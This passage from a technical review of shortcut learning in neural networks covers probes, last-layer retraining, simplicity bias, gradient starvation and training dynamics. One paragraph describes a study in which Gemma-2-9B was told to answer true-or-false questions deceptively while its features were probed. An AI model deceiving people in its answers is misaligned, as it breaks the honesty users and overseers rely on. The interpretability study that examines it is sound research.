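The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half, the cue, showed the same 0 or 1 as before, and the bottom half, the core feature, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always predicted the label, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. Yet a linear probe could still read the bottom half accurately from the networks' activations for digits and clothes, though not for cars and trucks, the hardest of the three pairs. When the top half predicted the label 99%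 of the time, the probe nearly matched the best achievable accuracy on all three.

Retraining only a model's last layer can reduce its reliance on the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues kept everything in the trained network except its final layer, which combines the internal features into an answer, and trained a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The rest of the network had not changed, so it must already have contained the features needed to recognize the birds.

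A model's reliance on a cue sometimes comes partly from layers before the final one. In the same paper, retraining the final layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures raised how often it decided by shape, when shape and texture conflicted, from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, whose tests included medical data, also concluded that retraining the final layer can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves a model susceptible to spurious cues.

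In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) clarified why retraining helps. They varied the ratio of conflict to matching examples in both the original training data and the retraining data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining gave large gains only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. Worst-group accuracy was then close to that of a network trained with the better balance throughout. This fits the idea that the network learns both features during ordinary training and the final layer weights them to suit the data, but the experiments don't explain how the network learned the core feature.

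Probes can also mislead in the other direction, by finding information that plays little part in the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a few features. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with an existing probe for truth and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

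Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing the shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the difference was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%). The result also comes from one model and one probe, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

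How a researcher fits the probe also matters. In a toy language model, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary least-squares probes could decode a quantity along directions that failed under intervention. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often score well while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept. For example, a bird probe trained on the standard Waterbirds training images could reach 95% accuracy using only the background. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this by training their probes on balanced data.

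The amount of internal activity devoted to a feature also doesn't show how much a model uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report both an easy feature and a hard one perfectly. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the network's last internal layer, and the hard one only about 5%. Someone who looked only at the main patterns of activity could easily miss the hard feature.

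For these reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming those hypotheses by other means, such as interventions. A paired-input test is a simple intervention on the input.

### How measurements go wrong

Too few conflict examples make every measure noisy. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 75%, a test on 64 images has a margin of error of about 11 points. Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. With four groups of 64 images and a true accuracy of 90% on each, the lowest measured score would average about 86%.

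A single training run is also weak evidence. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.4 points in worst-group accuracy but only 0.1 points in average accuracy. A three-point difference in worst-group accuracy between two runs could therefore easily be chance. Showing every run is better than showing only the mean, because a mean of 50% on conflict examples could come from runs that all mix the two rules or from runs that each follow one rule completely. Hermann and colleagues computed shortcut bias separately for each of ten runs before averaging.

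Repeating a run does not remove differences caused by the training recipe. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 74.9% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, about 15 points above Sagawa and colleagues' figure. A study of a new cue or remedy therefore needs its own baseline trained under the same settings.

Choosing when to stop training can also distort the result. Worst-group accuracy changes so much during training that a researcher who keeps the version with the best score on conflict examples is no longer measuring what ordinary training produces. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, nearly all remedies in this field use data with group labels for tuning, even those that don't use the labels in training. That is reasonable if the aim is to build the most robust model possible and such data will be available, but it gives a misleading estimate of what a network tends to learn on its own.

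On Waterbirds this can happen by accident, because the standard validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, is better balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues attribute part of one retraining method's reported success to its use of that set. To measure what ordinary training does, researchers should fix the stopping rule in advance or choose the stopping point using held-out examples with the same cue strength as the training data.

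## How strong and how easy to read a cue must be

A network may use a cue because it is reliable or because it is easy to extract, and changing the cue's strength does not show which. Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties separately in their 2023 experiments. They measured shortcut bias, which is how much more the model relies on the cue than the best classifier does.

### A generator with two settings per feature

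Their generator makes each item as follows:

1. Choose one of two classes, +1 or −1.
2. Draw a value for the cue and a value for the core feature from that class's bell curves, as in the previous section. Each feature's *μ* sets its strength.
3. Multiply each value by a scale factor *a*, then by a fixed random direction in 100 dimensions. Each value is now a list of 100 numbers.
4. Add the two lists to get the network's input.

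The scale factor controls the cue's availability. Multiplying the cue by 64 adds no information about the label, and a linear classifier can undo this by dividing the cue's weight by 64. The best classifier therefore makes the same predictions at every scale, so if a network's predictions change with the scale, the cause is the network or its training.

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on datasets of 3,200 items each, and in every dataset the core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time. They varied the cue's strength up to the same 90% and made its scale equal to or larger than the core feature's. Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

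### When the easier cue wins

When both features were 90% reliable, the networks preferred the one with the larger scale. If the cue's scale was large enough, they over-relied on it even when it was less reliable than the core feature. The correlation between the features within each class was 0.6, but correlations of 0.4 and 0.8 led to the same conclusion.

The researchers plotted one network with a shortcut bias of 0.53, but a network with that bias can still follow the cue in fewer than half of conflicts. With an 85% cue, the best classifier has a reliance of about −0.67. A bias of 0.53 would raise this to −0.14, which means following the cue in about 43% of conflicts.

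Hermann and colleagues found that bias also grew with depth when an 85% cue had 64 times the core feature's scale. This seems to conflict with Sreekumar and Boddeti's finding that larger networks relied less on the cue when the core feature was complex. A likely explanation is that a small network cannot fit the bent arms of Sreekumar and Boddeti's windmill, whereas even a one-layer network can extract the core feature in Hermann and colleagues' task. Extra layers would then add no ability that the second task requires.

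The type of unit also affected the bias. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, a tanh unit squashes its input into the range from −1 to 1, and a linear unit does neither. In networks with two layers of 128 units, with both features at 90% and the cue at 32 times the scale, ReLU and tanh units produced more bias than linear units. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to cause a bias, while linear networks had relatively little.

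The generator can also make a feature harder to extract by passing it through a random network before adding it to the input, which Hermann and colleagues call nesting. When both features had the same scale, networks relied more on a cue that passed through no extra layers than on a core feature that passed through several, although this result comes from only three runs.

The researchers found a similar effect in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the cue and the square's colour was the core feature. When both were 90% reliable, shortcut bias increased as the researchers enlarged the circle from 400 pixels to five times that area. At four times the original area, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less reliable than the square's.

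They then changed the backgrounds in Waterbirds, training at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Removing patches of the background, removing its colour, blurring it or adding noise all made the networks rely more on the bird. Enlarging the bird had the same effect, but it makes the core feature easier to see as well as hiding some of the cue, so the changes to the background alone are better evidence about the cue.

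### Earlier contests between easy and hard features

Three earlier studies compared features that differ in how easy they are to learn. These studies changed what a network must compute to read a feature, whereas Hermann and colleagues mostly changed the feature's size.

Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020) trained small networks on 256 strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could read. The other half contained a hard feature based on XOR, which is true when two values differ and which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match rate was varied from 50% to 100%. They then tested each feature with the other made uninformative.

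When the easy feature was weak, the networks used the hard one, so 256 examples were enough to learn it. But they relied more on the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time, although a rule based on the hard feature would have been ten percentage points more accurate.

In the same paper, Hermann and Lampinen trained two image networks on pictures in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. A probe could read colour from the trained networks better than shape, and shape better than texture. Probes on untrained networks gave the same order. Training sometimes made the less readable property harder to read than it was before training, although it predicted every label.

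*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) ran a larger test, using drawings of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted one of three labels perfectly. The researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer ten times each. When they scored the networks as if colour defined the label, accuracy was close to 100% for all three types. The fully connected network and the vision transformer scored 33.3%, or chance, on every other property. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order, and when the researchers left colour out, size became the main cue.

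On photographs of faces, the same networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these properties fully explained their perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reported the most extreme results. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as that feature alone allows. A "linear" feature has one class on each side of a single boundary. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four pieces and seven bands need six.

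Their main synthetic dataset had one linear feature and 49 more complex, five-band features, each sufficient to predict every label. Scrambling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the data and the networks were sufficient for learning them.

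Shah and colleagues then weakened the linear feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, and gave the other features seven bands. Six networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data from the same distribution, but scrambling the linear feature cut their accuracy to about 50%. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, which suggests that they memorized most of the training items whose labels the linear feature could not predict. Tuning the learning rate and three other settings did not help.

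They found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a 1 to a truck. Four large networks used only the digit, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle pictures alone. A later paper, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), qualifies this result: networks generally do attend to the vehicle if the analysis keeps only their top-ranked components. This fits the probe results on two-part images in the previous section.

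| Experiment | Easier feature | Harder feature | Which one networks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen, strings | linear, 80% reliable | XOR, 90% reliable | mostly the easier one |
| *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, drawings | colour, 100% | size, shape and orientation, 100% each | colour, almost exclusively |
| Shah and colleagues, synthetic data | linear, 95% | seven-band, 100% | only the easier one |
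| Hermann and colleagues, circle and square | colour of the larger object, 90% | colour of the smaller object, 90% | biased towards the larger object |

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of their result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The data have one linear feature, one three-band feature and many dimensions of noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of dimensions. The weights on the three-band feature have hardly moved from their random starting values. The proof covers only a short period of training, so the network might still learn the three-band feature later.

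### The kernel explanation

Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to explain why ReLU networks respond to scale. The kernel takes two inputs and measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so it determines what the network learns from a given dataset.

A kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that it rescales without changing their shape. The eigenvalue is the amount of rescaling. A network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

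For a linear network, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. If the data form two tight clusters, one for each class, this kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, which gives each input's position along the line through the two cluster centres. The ReLU kernel has that eigenfunction and a second one, which depends on the input's length and the squared cosine of its angle to the line.

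The researchers then altered the scale of each feature in the formula for the learned function and calculated how sensitive the function was to the change. In the linear case, rescaling a feature multiplies the whole function by a constant, so the network is equally sensitive to both features. In the ReLU case, the first difference between the two sensitivities is proportional to

(*a*₁*a*₂*μ*₁*μ*₂)⁸ (*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²)

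where 1 stands for the cue and 2 for the core feature. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*. If the features are equally strong, the one with the larger scale always wins. Against a 90% core feature, the formula favours an 85% cue once its scale is 1.24 times as large. A 75% cue needs 1.9 times the scale and a 60% cue about five times.

These figures predict the direction of the bias but not its size. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative, so it is tiny for small changes of scale. The derivation also assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, very little variation within each class, and a quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel. It does not explain why more layers increase the bias.

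The theorem about linear networks also uses a different meaning of "unbiased" from the experiments. In the same two-cluster limit, a linear network's output is proportional to *a*₁²*μ*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂²*μ*₂*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the original values of the features. Doubling the cue's scale therefore quadruples its weight, which counts as a bias in the experiments. Real linear networks probably avoid this because values vary within each class, and a linear network trained for long enough can use that variation to undo the scaling.

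### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the assumption of tight clusters, since real images within a group vary widely. They analysed a linear network on data with large clusters of examples that match the shortcut and small clusters of examples that conflict with it. In their account, a network's features are the eigenfunctions of its neural tangent kernel, and shortcuts are the features with the largest eigenvalues, because most of the data lie in their direction.

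Large clusters also have more influence on the final network. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and all at distance *m* from zero, the network's weight on the direction of a cluster is, ignoring its sign,

*πm* / (*σ*² + *πm*²)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data and *σ*² is the variance within clusters. At 95% cue strength with two equal classes, each matching cluster holds 47.5% of the data and each conflict cluster 2.5%. With *m* = 1 and *σ*² = 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, a tenfold difference. With *σ*² = 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.71, and with no variance at all both equal 1.

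Linear networks can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut. This is consistent with the finding that they have little shortcut bias, because Lim and colleagues explain total reliance on the cue, whereas shortcut bias measures only reliance beyond that of the best linear rule. These weights minimize the average squared error of a linear rule, so a network that reaches them has no such excess.

The same paper tests another explanation of shortcut learning, which is that models learn shortcuts because cross-entropy, a common loss function, pushes examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. A known remedy is to penalize large outputs. Lim and colleagues proved that, in a linear network, a very strong penalty leads to the same decision boundary as training on squared error, which still favours large clusters. Removing the push away from the boundary is therefore not enough to remove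 the shortcut.

Lim and colleagues also proposed a way to measure availability in real datasets. They take a sample of 500 training images and write down the label, +1 or −1, that a given rule would assign to each. The rule's availability is

*g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖)

where *g* is the list of labels and *K* is the table of kernel values for every pair of images. The score is high if images with the same label under the rule are also similar according to the kernel. In digit images with a patch in the corner as the cue, the patch's score rose as the researchers enlarged it from one pixel to a 7 × 7 square, which fits the earlier results on object size.

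The evidence from more realistic images is weaker. After 1,000 training steps with cross-entropy, the shortcut's lead over the true label was 0.098 on Colored MNIST but only 0.015 on Waterbirds, with a spread of 0.045 across five runs. Training on squared error gave a clearer lead on Waterbirds, 0.018 with a spread of 0.008. The researchers also chose the Waterbirds shortcut based on the network's predictions on test images. This shortcut labels a picture "waterbird" only if both the bird and the background fit, so it depends on more than the background.

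When Lim and colleagues made a cue match the label more often, its measured availability also increased, which makes strength and availability harder to separate. Their theory suggests that this happens because a stronger cue puts more examples into the large clusters, so the cue's direction accounts for more of the kernel. Availability measured this way therefore depends on the mix of training examples as well as on the feature and the network.

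In Hermann and colleagues' generator, scale and strength can be set independently, but their formula for ReLU networks combines the two into the product *aμ*, so the effect of each depends on the other. In natural data, where nobody sets the scale, a high availability score may partly reflect a strong correlation. Researchers could reduce this problem by calculating the score on a sample in which the cue predicts the label correctly only half the time.

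### Whether networks prefer simple features

The main difficulty with the common summary of these experiments, that networks prefer simple features, is that researchers define "simple" in different ways. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attributed the field's use of artificial datasets to the lack of a general definition of a feature. In 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* still found no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and argued that any definition must compare two features.

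Some definitions of simplicity also leave out part of what makes networks prefer one feature over another. In the main experiments of Hermann and colleagues, the cue and the core feature are both linear, so they are equally simple by the 2020 measure, which counts linear pieces. Networks still preferred the feature with the larger scale. Either scale must count as a kind of simplicity, or simplicity is only one of several things that make a feature available.

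A useful definition should also let researchers predict a network's preference before training. Hermann and Lampinen's probes on untrained networks come closest, since they require only labelled examples and the network's starting weights. Lim and colleagues' availability score can also be calculated at the start of training. Counting linear pieces requires knowing the exact shape of the data, which is practical only for artificial datasets. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) criticizes earlier measures on similar grounds and proposes one based on frequency instead.

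*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* measures a cue's complexity by the size of the smallest ResNet that can memorize the labels with less than 1% error. Colour took 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the size of the largest network tested. The ResNet preferred the cues in the same order, from simplest to most complex, although four cues would match by chance one time in 24. The paper's explanation is that simple rules occupy far more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at one.

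To test that explanation, the researchers took networks that each relied on one cue, disturbed their weights and retrained them on data in which all the cues agreed. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large disturbances, as the theory predicted. But reliance on shape survived larger disturbances than reliance on size, the reverse of the order the theory predicted from their complexity.

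The availability score of Lim and colleagues also failed in one of their tests. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random starting weights. The rule "water background means waterbird" had a lower score than the true label, but the trained network's answers matched that rule more closely than they matched the true label. At first, the network had classified every picture as a landbird, the larger class, which raised the true label's score relative to the background rule's. An availability score can therefore fail to detect one shortcut when another is present.

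How easy a cue is to read also depends on what the network has learned before, not just on the image. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats in data where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When the network started from random weights, coat colour was more available than the type of animal, and the network relied on it. When the network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, the type of animal was more available and the network relied more on that.

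The amount of training data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and correct its predictions on the training data. The description has a fixed length, but the corrections take more bits as the number of examples grows, so a complex core feature becomes worthwhile once there are enough examples in which the cue is wrong.

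Suppose a core feature is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the cue. Correcting the errors of a cue with 85% strength takes about 0.61 bits per example, so the core feature gives a shorter total description after about 1,640 examples. At 99% strength, the corrections take 0.08 bits per example, and the core feature gives a shorter total description only after about 12,400 examples. With perfect confounding, the cue needs no corrections, so its total description is always shorter.

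More data can also lead a network to adopt an unreliable cue. If the cue is complex but improves training accuracy, the network may adopt it only when the dataset is large. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on a version of Colored MNIST with added watermarks, and the features that networks used changed with dataset size as the theory predicts. But applying the theory requires estimating each rule's description length, which is hard for natural features.

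Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found that data plays a similar role, using features whose strength and difficulty he could set exactly. Each feature is a string of bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Lengthening the string makes the feature harder to learn, and adding random errors makes it less reliable. When trained on data with two such features, one of them 8 bits long and 85% reliable, both a transformer and a simpler fully connected network learned to use the better feature in every case with 80,000 or more training examples.

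More data does not always solve the problem. Paren also combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one longer feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks usually failed to use the reliable feature once it was 10 bits or longer. Unlimited new examples helped the fully connected network, but the transformer often did worse, because varied data slowed its learning.

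The transformer handled unreliable features better than the fully connected network did, but it handled long features worse. The comparison is inexact because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and was trained with different settings. Still, it suggests that the ranking of features by ease may differ between architectures, even though colour won with all three architectures in the 2021 contest.

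A preference for simple rules also depends on design choices within a single architecture. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that the preference comes from ReLU activation functions. They searched for replacements suited to each task and found some that favour more complex functions and perform better in cases of shortcut learning. For ordinary image classification, the best replacements they found were nearly identical to ReLUs.

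## What is learned first during training

The experiments in the previous section mostly compared finished networks. Tracking networks through training shows that they usually learn the cue first when it is much simpler than the core feature. Whether they later learn the core feature equally well depends largely on how many conflict examples there are.

### The XOR task

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked through both questions mathematically for a small network. Each example in their data is a list of *d* values, each of them +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two values together:

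*y* = −*x*₁*x*₂

The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the XOR rule. The third value, *x*₃, is the cue. It equals the label except in a share *λ* of the examples, called the conflict examples, so the cue strength is 1 − *λ*. The remaining *d* − 3 values are random noise. No labels are wrong, so the XOR rule is correct for every example.

The cue is simpler because a network can read it from a single value. Neither *x*₁ nor *x*₂ alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them, and the smallest network that does this optimally has four hidden units.

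LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit has a weight for every input value and an output weight, whose sign determines which class the unit moves the prediction toward. They trained all the weights together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Every batch was new, so memorizing examples could not help.

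### The phases of training

One run that illustrates the process used *d* = 100 and *λ* = 0.1, so the cue was right 90% of the time. The network had ten hidden units and was trained on 5,000 examples per step.

1. **Phase Ia** is very short. In some units, the cue weight starts with the opposite sign to the output weight, so the unit pushes the answer away from the cue. Training reverses these cue weights until the signs agree in every unit.
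2. **Phase Ib** is a period of exponential growth. The cue weights and the XOR weights both grow at a roughly constant percentage rate, but the cue weights have a large head start. The extra push that gets the XOR weights going is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, or 10 in this run. By the end of the phase, the network's answers follow the cue on almost every input.
3. **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The network is now confidently right on the matching examples, so they produce little error. The cue weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

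The weights for the cue and the weights for XOR both grow in Phase Ib, so the network starts learning XOR before it has finished learning the cue. The cue is learned first in the sense that it controls the network's answers earlier than XOR does.

### What the theorem proves

According to the main theorem, if *λ* shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the number of values *d* increases, accuracy on matching examples approaches 100% and accuracy on conflict examples approaches 0%. This holds after roughly as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue.

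The condition tightens slowly as *d* grows, with 1/log *d* falling from about 0.22 when *d* is 100 to 0.14 at 1,000 and 0.07 at a million. Because the condition describes a trend, no single run can satisfy or violate it. The illustrated run shows the phases, but its 10% of conflict examples is only about half of 1/log 100, so it is not especially extreme.

The proof needs this condition only for Phase II. The result that the cue takes over first also holds when *λ* stays constant. The theorem covers only a limited period of training, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later. It assumes a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and new data at every step, and both assumptions matter for the experiments below.

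### When conflict examples stay common

LaBonte and Muthukumar's evidence for constant *λ* is only preliminary, but it suggests that the core feature does catch up. In their account, the cue weights stop growing once the network's confidence in the cue equals the cue's actual strength. If the weights overshoot that point, they start to shrink.

In simulations with *d* = 100 and a large enough *λ*, the cue weights rose and then fell, and several hidden units learned the XOR rule at around step 500. The network eventually classified both matching and conflict examples correctly, but it still retained the cue. Some units specialized in XOR while others kept their large cue weights.

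The researchers also analysed a simplified version with a single unit. Once the cue weight has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

2*λ*(1 − *λ*) log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*)

The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are conflict examples, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. The core feature therefore eventually overtakes the cue at all three settings, but it takes about 30 times as long with 0.1% conflict examples as with 10%. With perfect confounding, the rate is zero. There is still no proof for the full network.

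### Gradient starvation

The network learns the core feature more slowly because relying on the cue leaves little error to learn from. In cross-entropy training, each example changes the weights in proportion to its remaining error, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the right label.

Suppose a network uses only the cue and has the right level of confidence in it, 1 − *λ*. Its error is *λ* on each matching example and 1 − *λ* on each conflict example. Matching examples make up a share 1 − *λ* of the data and conflict examples a share *λ*, so each kind contributes a total error of *λ*(1 − *λ*). The two kinds push the cue weights in opposite directions by equal amounts, so those weights do not change. Both kinds push the core weights in the same direction, for a total of 2*λ*(1 − *λ*). Without a cue to learn, a network would start with an error of 1/2 on every example. The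 cue therefore changes the push towards the core feature by a factor of 4*λ*(1 − *λ*), a result that Qiu and colleagues derived in 2024.

The push towards the cue at the start of training also depends on *λ*. Conflict examples cancel part of the push from matching ones, so the net push is 1 − 2*λ* times what it would be if the cue were perfectly reliable.

| Cue strength | Conflict examples (*λ*) | Initial push towards the cue | Push towards the core feature once the network has learned the cue |
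|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

Raising the cue's strength from 95% to 99% hardly changes how fast the network learns the cue, but it weakens the training signal for the core feature by almost a factor of five.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of one present in only some of them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the idea into a general theory and demonstrated it with a network of 500 hidden units trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the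 researchers shifted the points slightly to leave a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

The paper proves that, for a very wide network and two features that tend to occur in the same examples, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. "Strength" here means a feature's prominence in the network's kernel, so it is closer to availability than to cue strength.

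The same researchers tested a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the error vanishes. On standard Colored MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they tuned the settings on test data. The penalized network had still learned the colours, and it followed them when an image contained only colour. These results fit the starvation account but don't rule out other explanations, because the best rule for that dataset follows colour anyway.

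### Cues of different complexity

XOR with a one-value cue is one combination of an easy and a hard feature. Qiu and colleagues varied both features, using the strings of +1s and −1s described earlier and a network with 100 hidden units. When the cue was the product of four entries, the core feature was the product of ten, and the cue strength was 90%, the network learned the cue almost completely before it made progress on the core feature.

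With staircase functions, by contrast, the network learned a seven-entry cue and a 14-entry core feature at the same time. Qiu and colleagues consider staircase functions more like natural data, in which simple parts of a feature help a network learn the harder parts. If they are right, learning the features one after the other, as in the XOR model, may be unusual.

The researchers also measured how long the network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. Simpler cues caused longer delays, but even a cue nearly as complex as the core feature caused a noticeable delay. Cue strength had little effect up to a threshold, above which training time rose sharply. In the table above, the push towards the core feature likewise weakens mostly at high cue strengths.

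As in the XOR simulations, separate groups of hidden units learned the two features. The network kept a strong cue after learning the core feature, but gradually lost a cue with a strength of only about 60%. The paper's formula for the loss helps explain the difference. If a network's output is the sum of a cue part and a core part, then with a 95% cue the best size for the cue part is 2.94 when the core part is zero. As the core part grows, the best size for the cue part falls, but only to 1.47. With a 60% cue, the two values are 0.41 and 0.20. A network with finite confidence in the core feature can therefore always lower its training loss a little by keeping the cue. This need not cause errors as long as the core part is larger, but the cue can determine the answer when the core feature is hard to read.

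### Model size and memorization

The XOR and Boolean experiments used new examples at every step. With a fixed training set, a network can instead memorize the conflict examples. Once it has, they produce almost no error and no longer push it towards the core feature.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested how this depends on model size. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, the task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the cue was gender. They weighted the training examples so that each combination of label and cue counted equally.

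| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large models fitted every conflict example in training and then failed on new ones, while their average accuracy improved. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favors solutions that require less memorization. A model that uses the cue has to memorize only the few conflict examples, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize every example in which that feature is unclear, and there may be more of those. In synthetic data with 90% matching examples, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers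 replaced the cue with noise, or made matching and conflict examples equally common, the large models did best.

Larger models do not always rely more on cues. As *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes, the result above concerns training that gives extra weight to the rarer groups. Under ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every model size. With the extra weight, small models did well because errors on conflict examples added more to the loss and the models were too small to memorize those examples. When the core feature was complex but clean, as in the windmill dataset, larger networks relied less on the cue.

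### Learning rate

The effect of size also depends on the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of learning rates, usually until the networks classified every training example correctly, then tested them on data in which the cue no longer predicted the label. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across these rates. Each Double MNIST image shows two digits side by side, with the brighter one as the cue.

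| Dataset | Network | Conflict examples in training | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity strings | fully connected | 10% | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Colored MNIST | fully connected | 2.5% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 2.5% | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 2.5% | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 2.5% | 42.0% | 95.7% |

Across learning rates on Colored MNIST, the larger ResNet's lowest score was about 13 points below the smaller one's, but its highest score was only five points below. Comparing model sizes at a single learning rate could therefore greatly overstate the effect of size. The benefit of a high learning rate also varied. For a vision transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates.

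Barsbey and colleagues think that large learning rates help by making the network overconfident in the cue early on. Suppose 2.5% of examples are conflict examples and the network always follows the cue. Raising its confidence from 73% to 99.3% then raises the conflict examples' share of the total loss from about 10% to 95%. Training therefore concentrates on the conflict examples, as if they had been given extra weight. This resembles the XOR simulations in which the cue weights overshot and then shrank. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a small learning rate.

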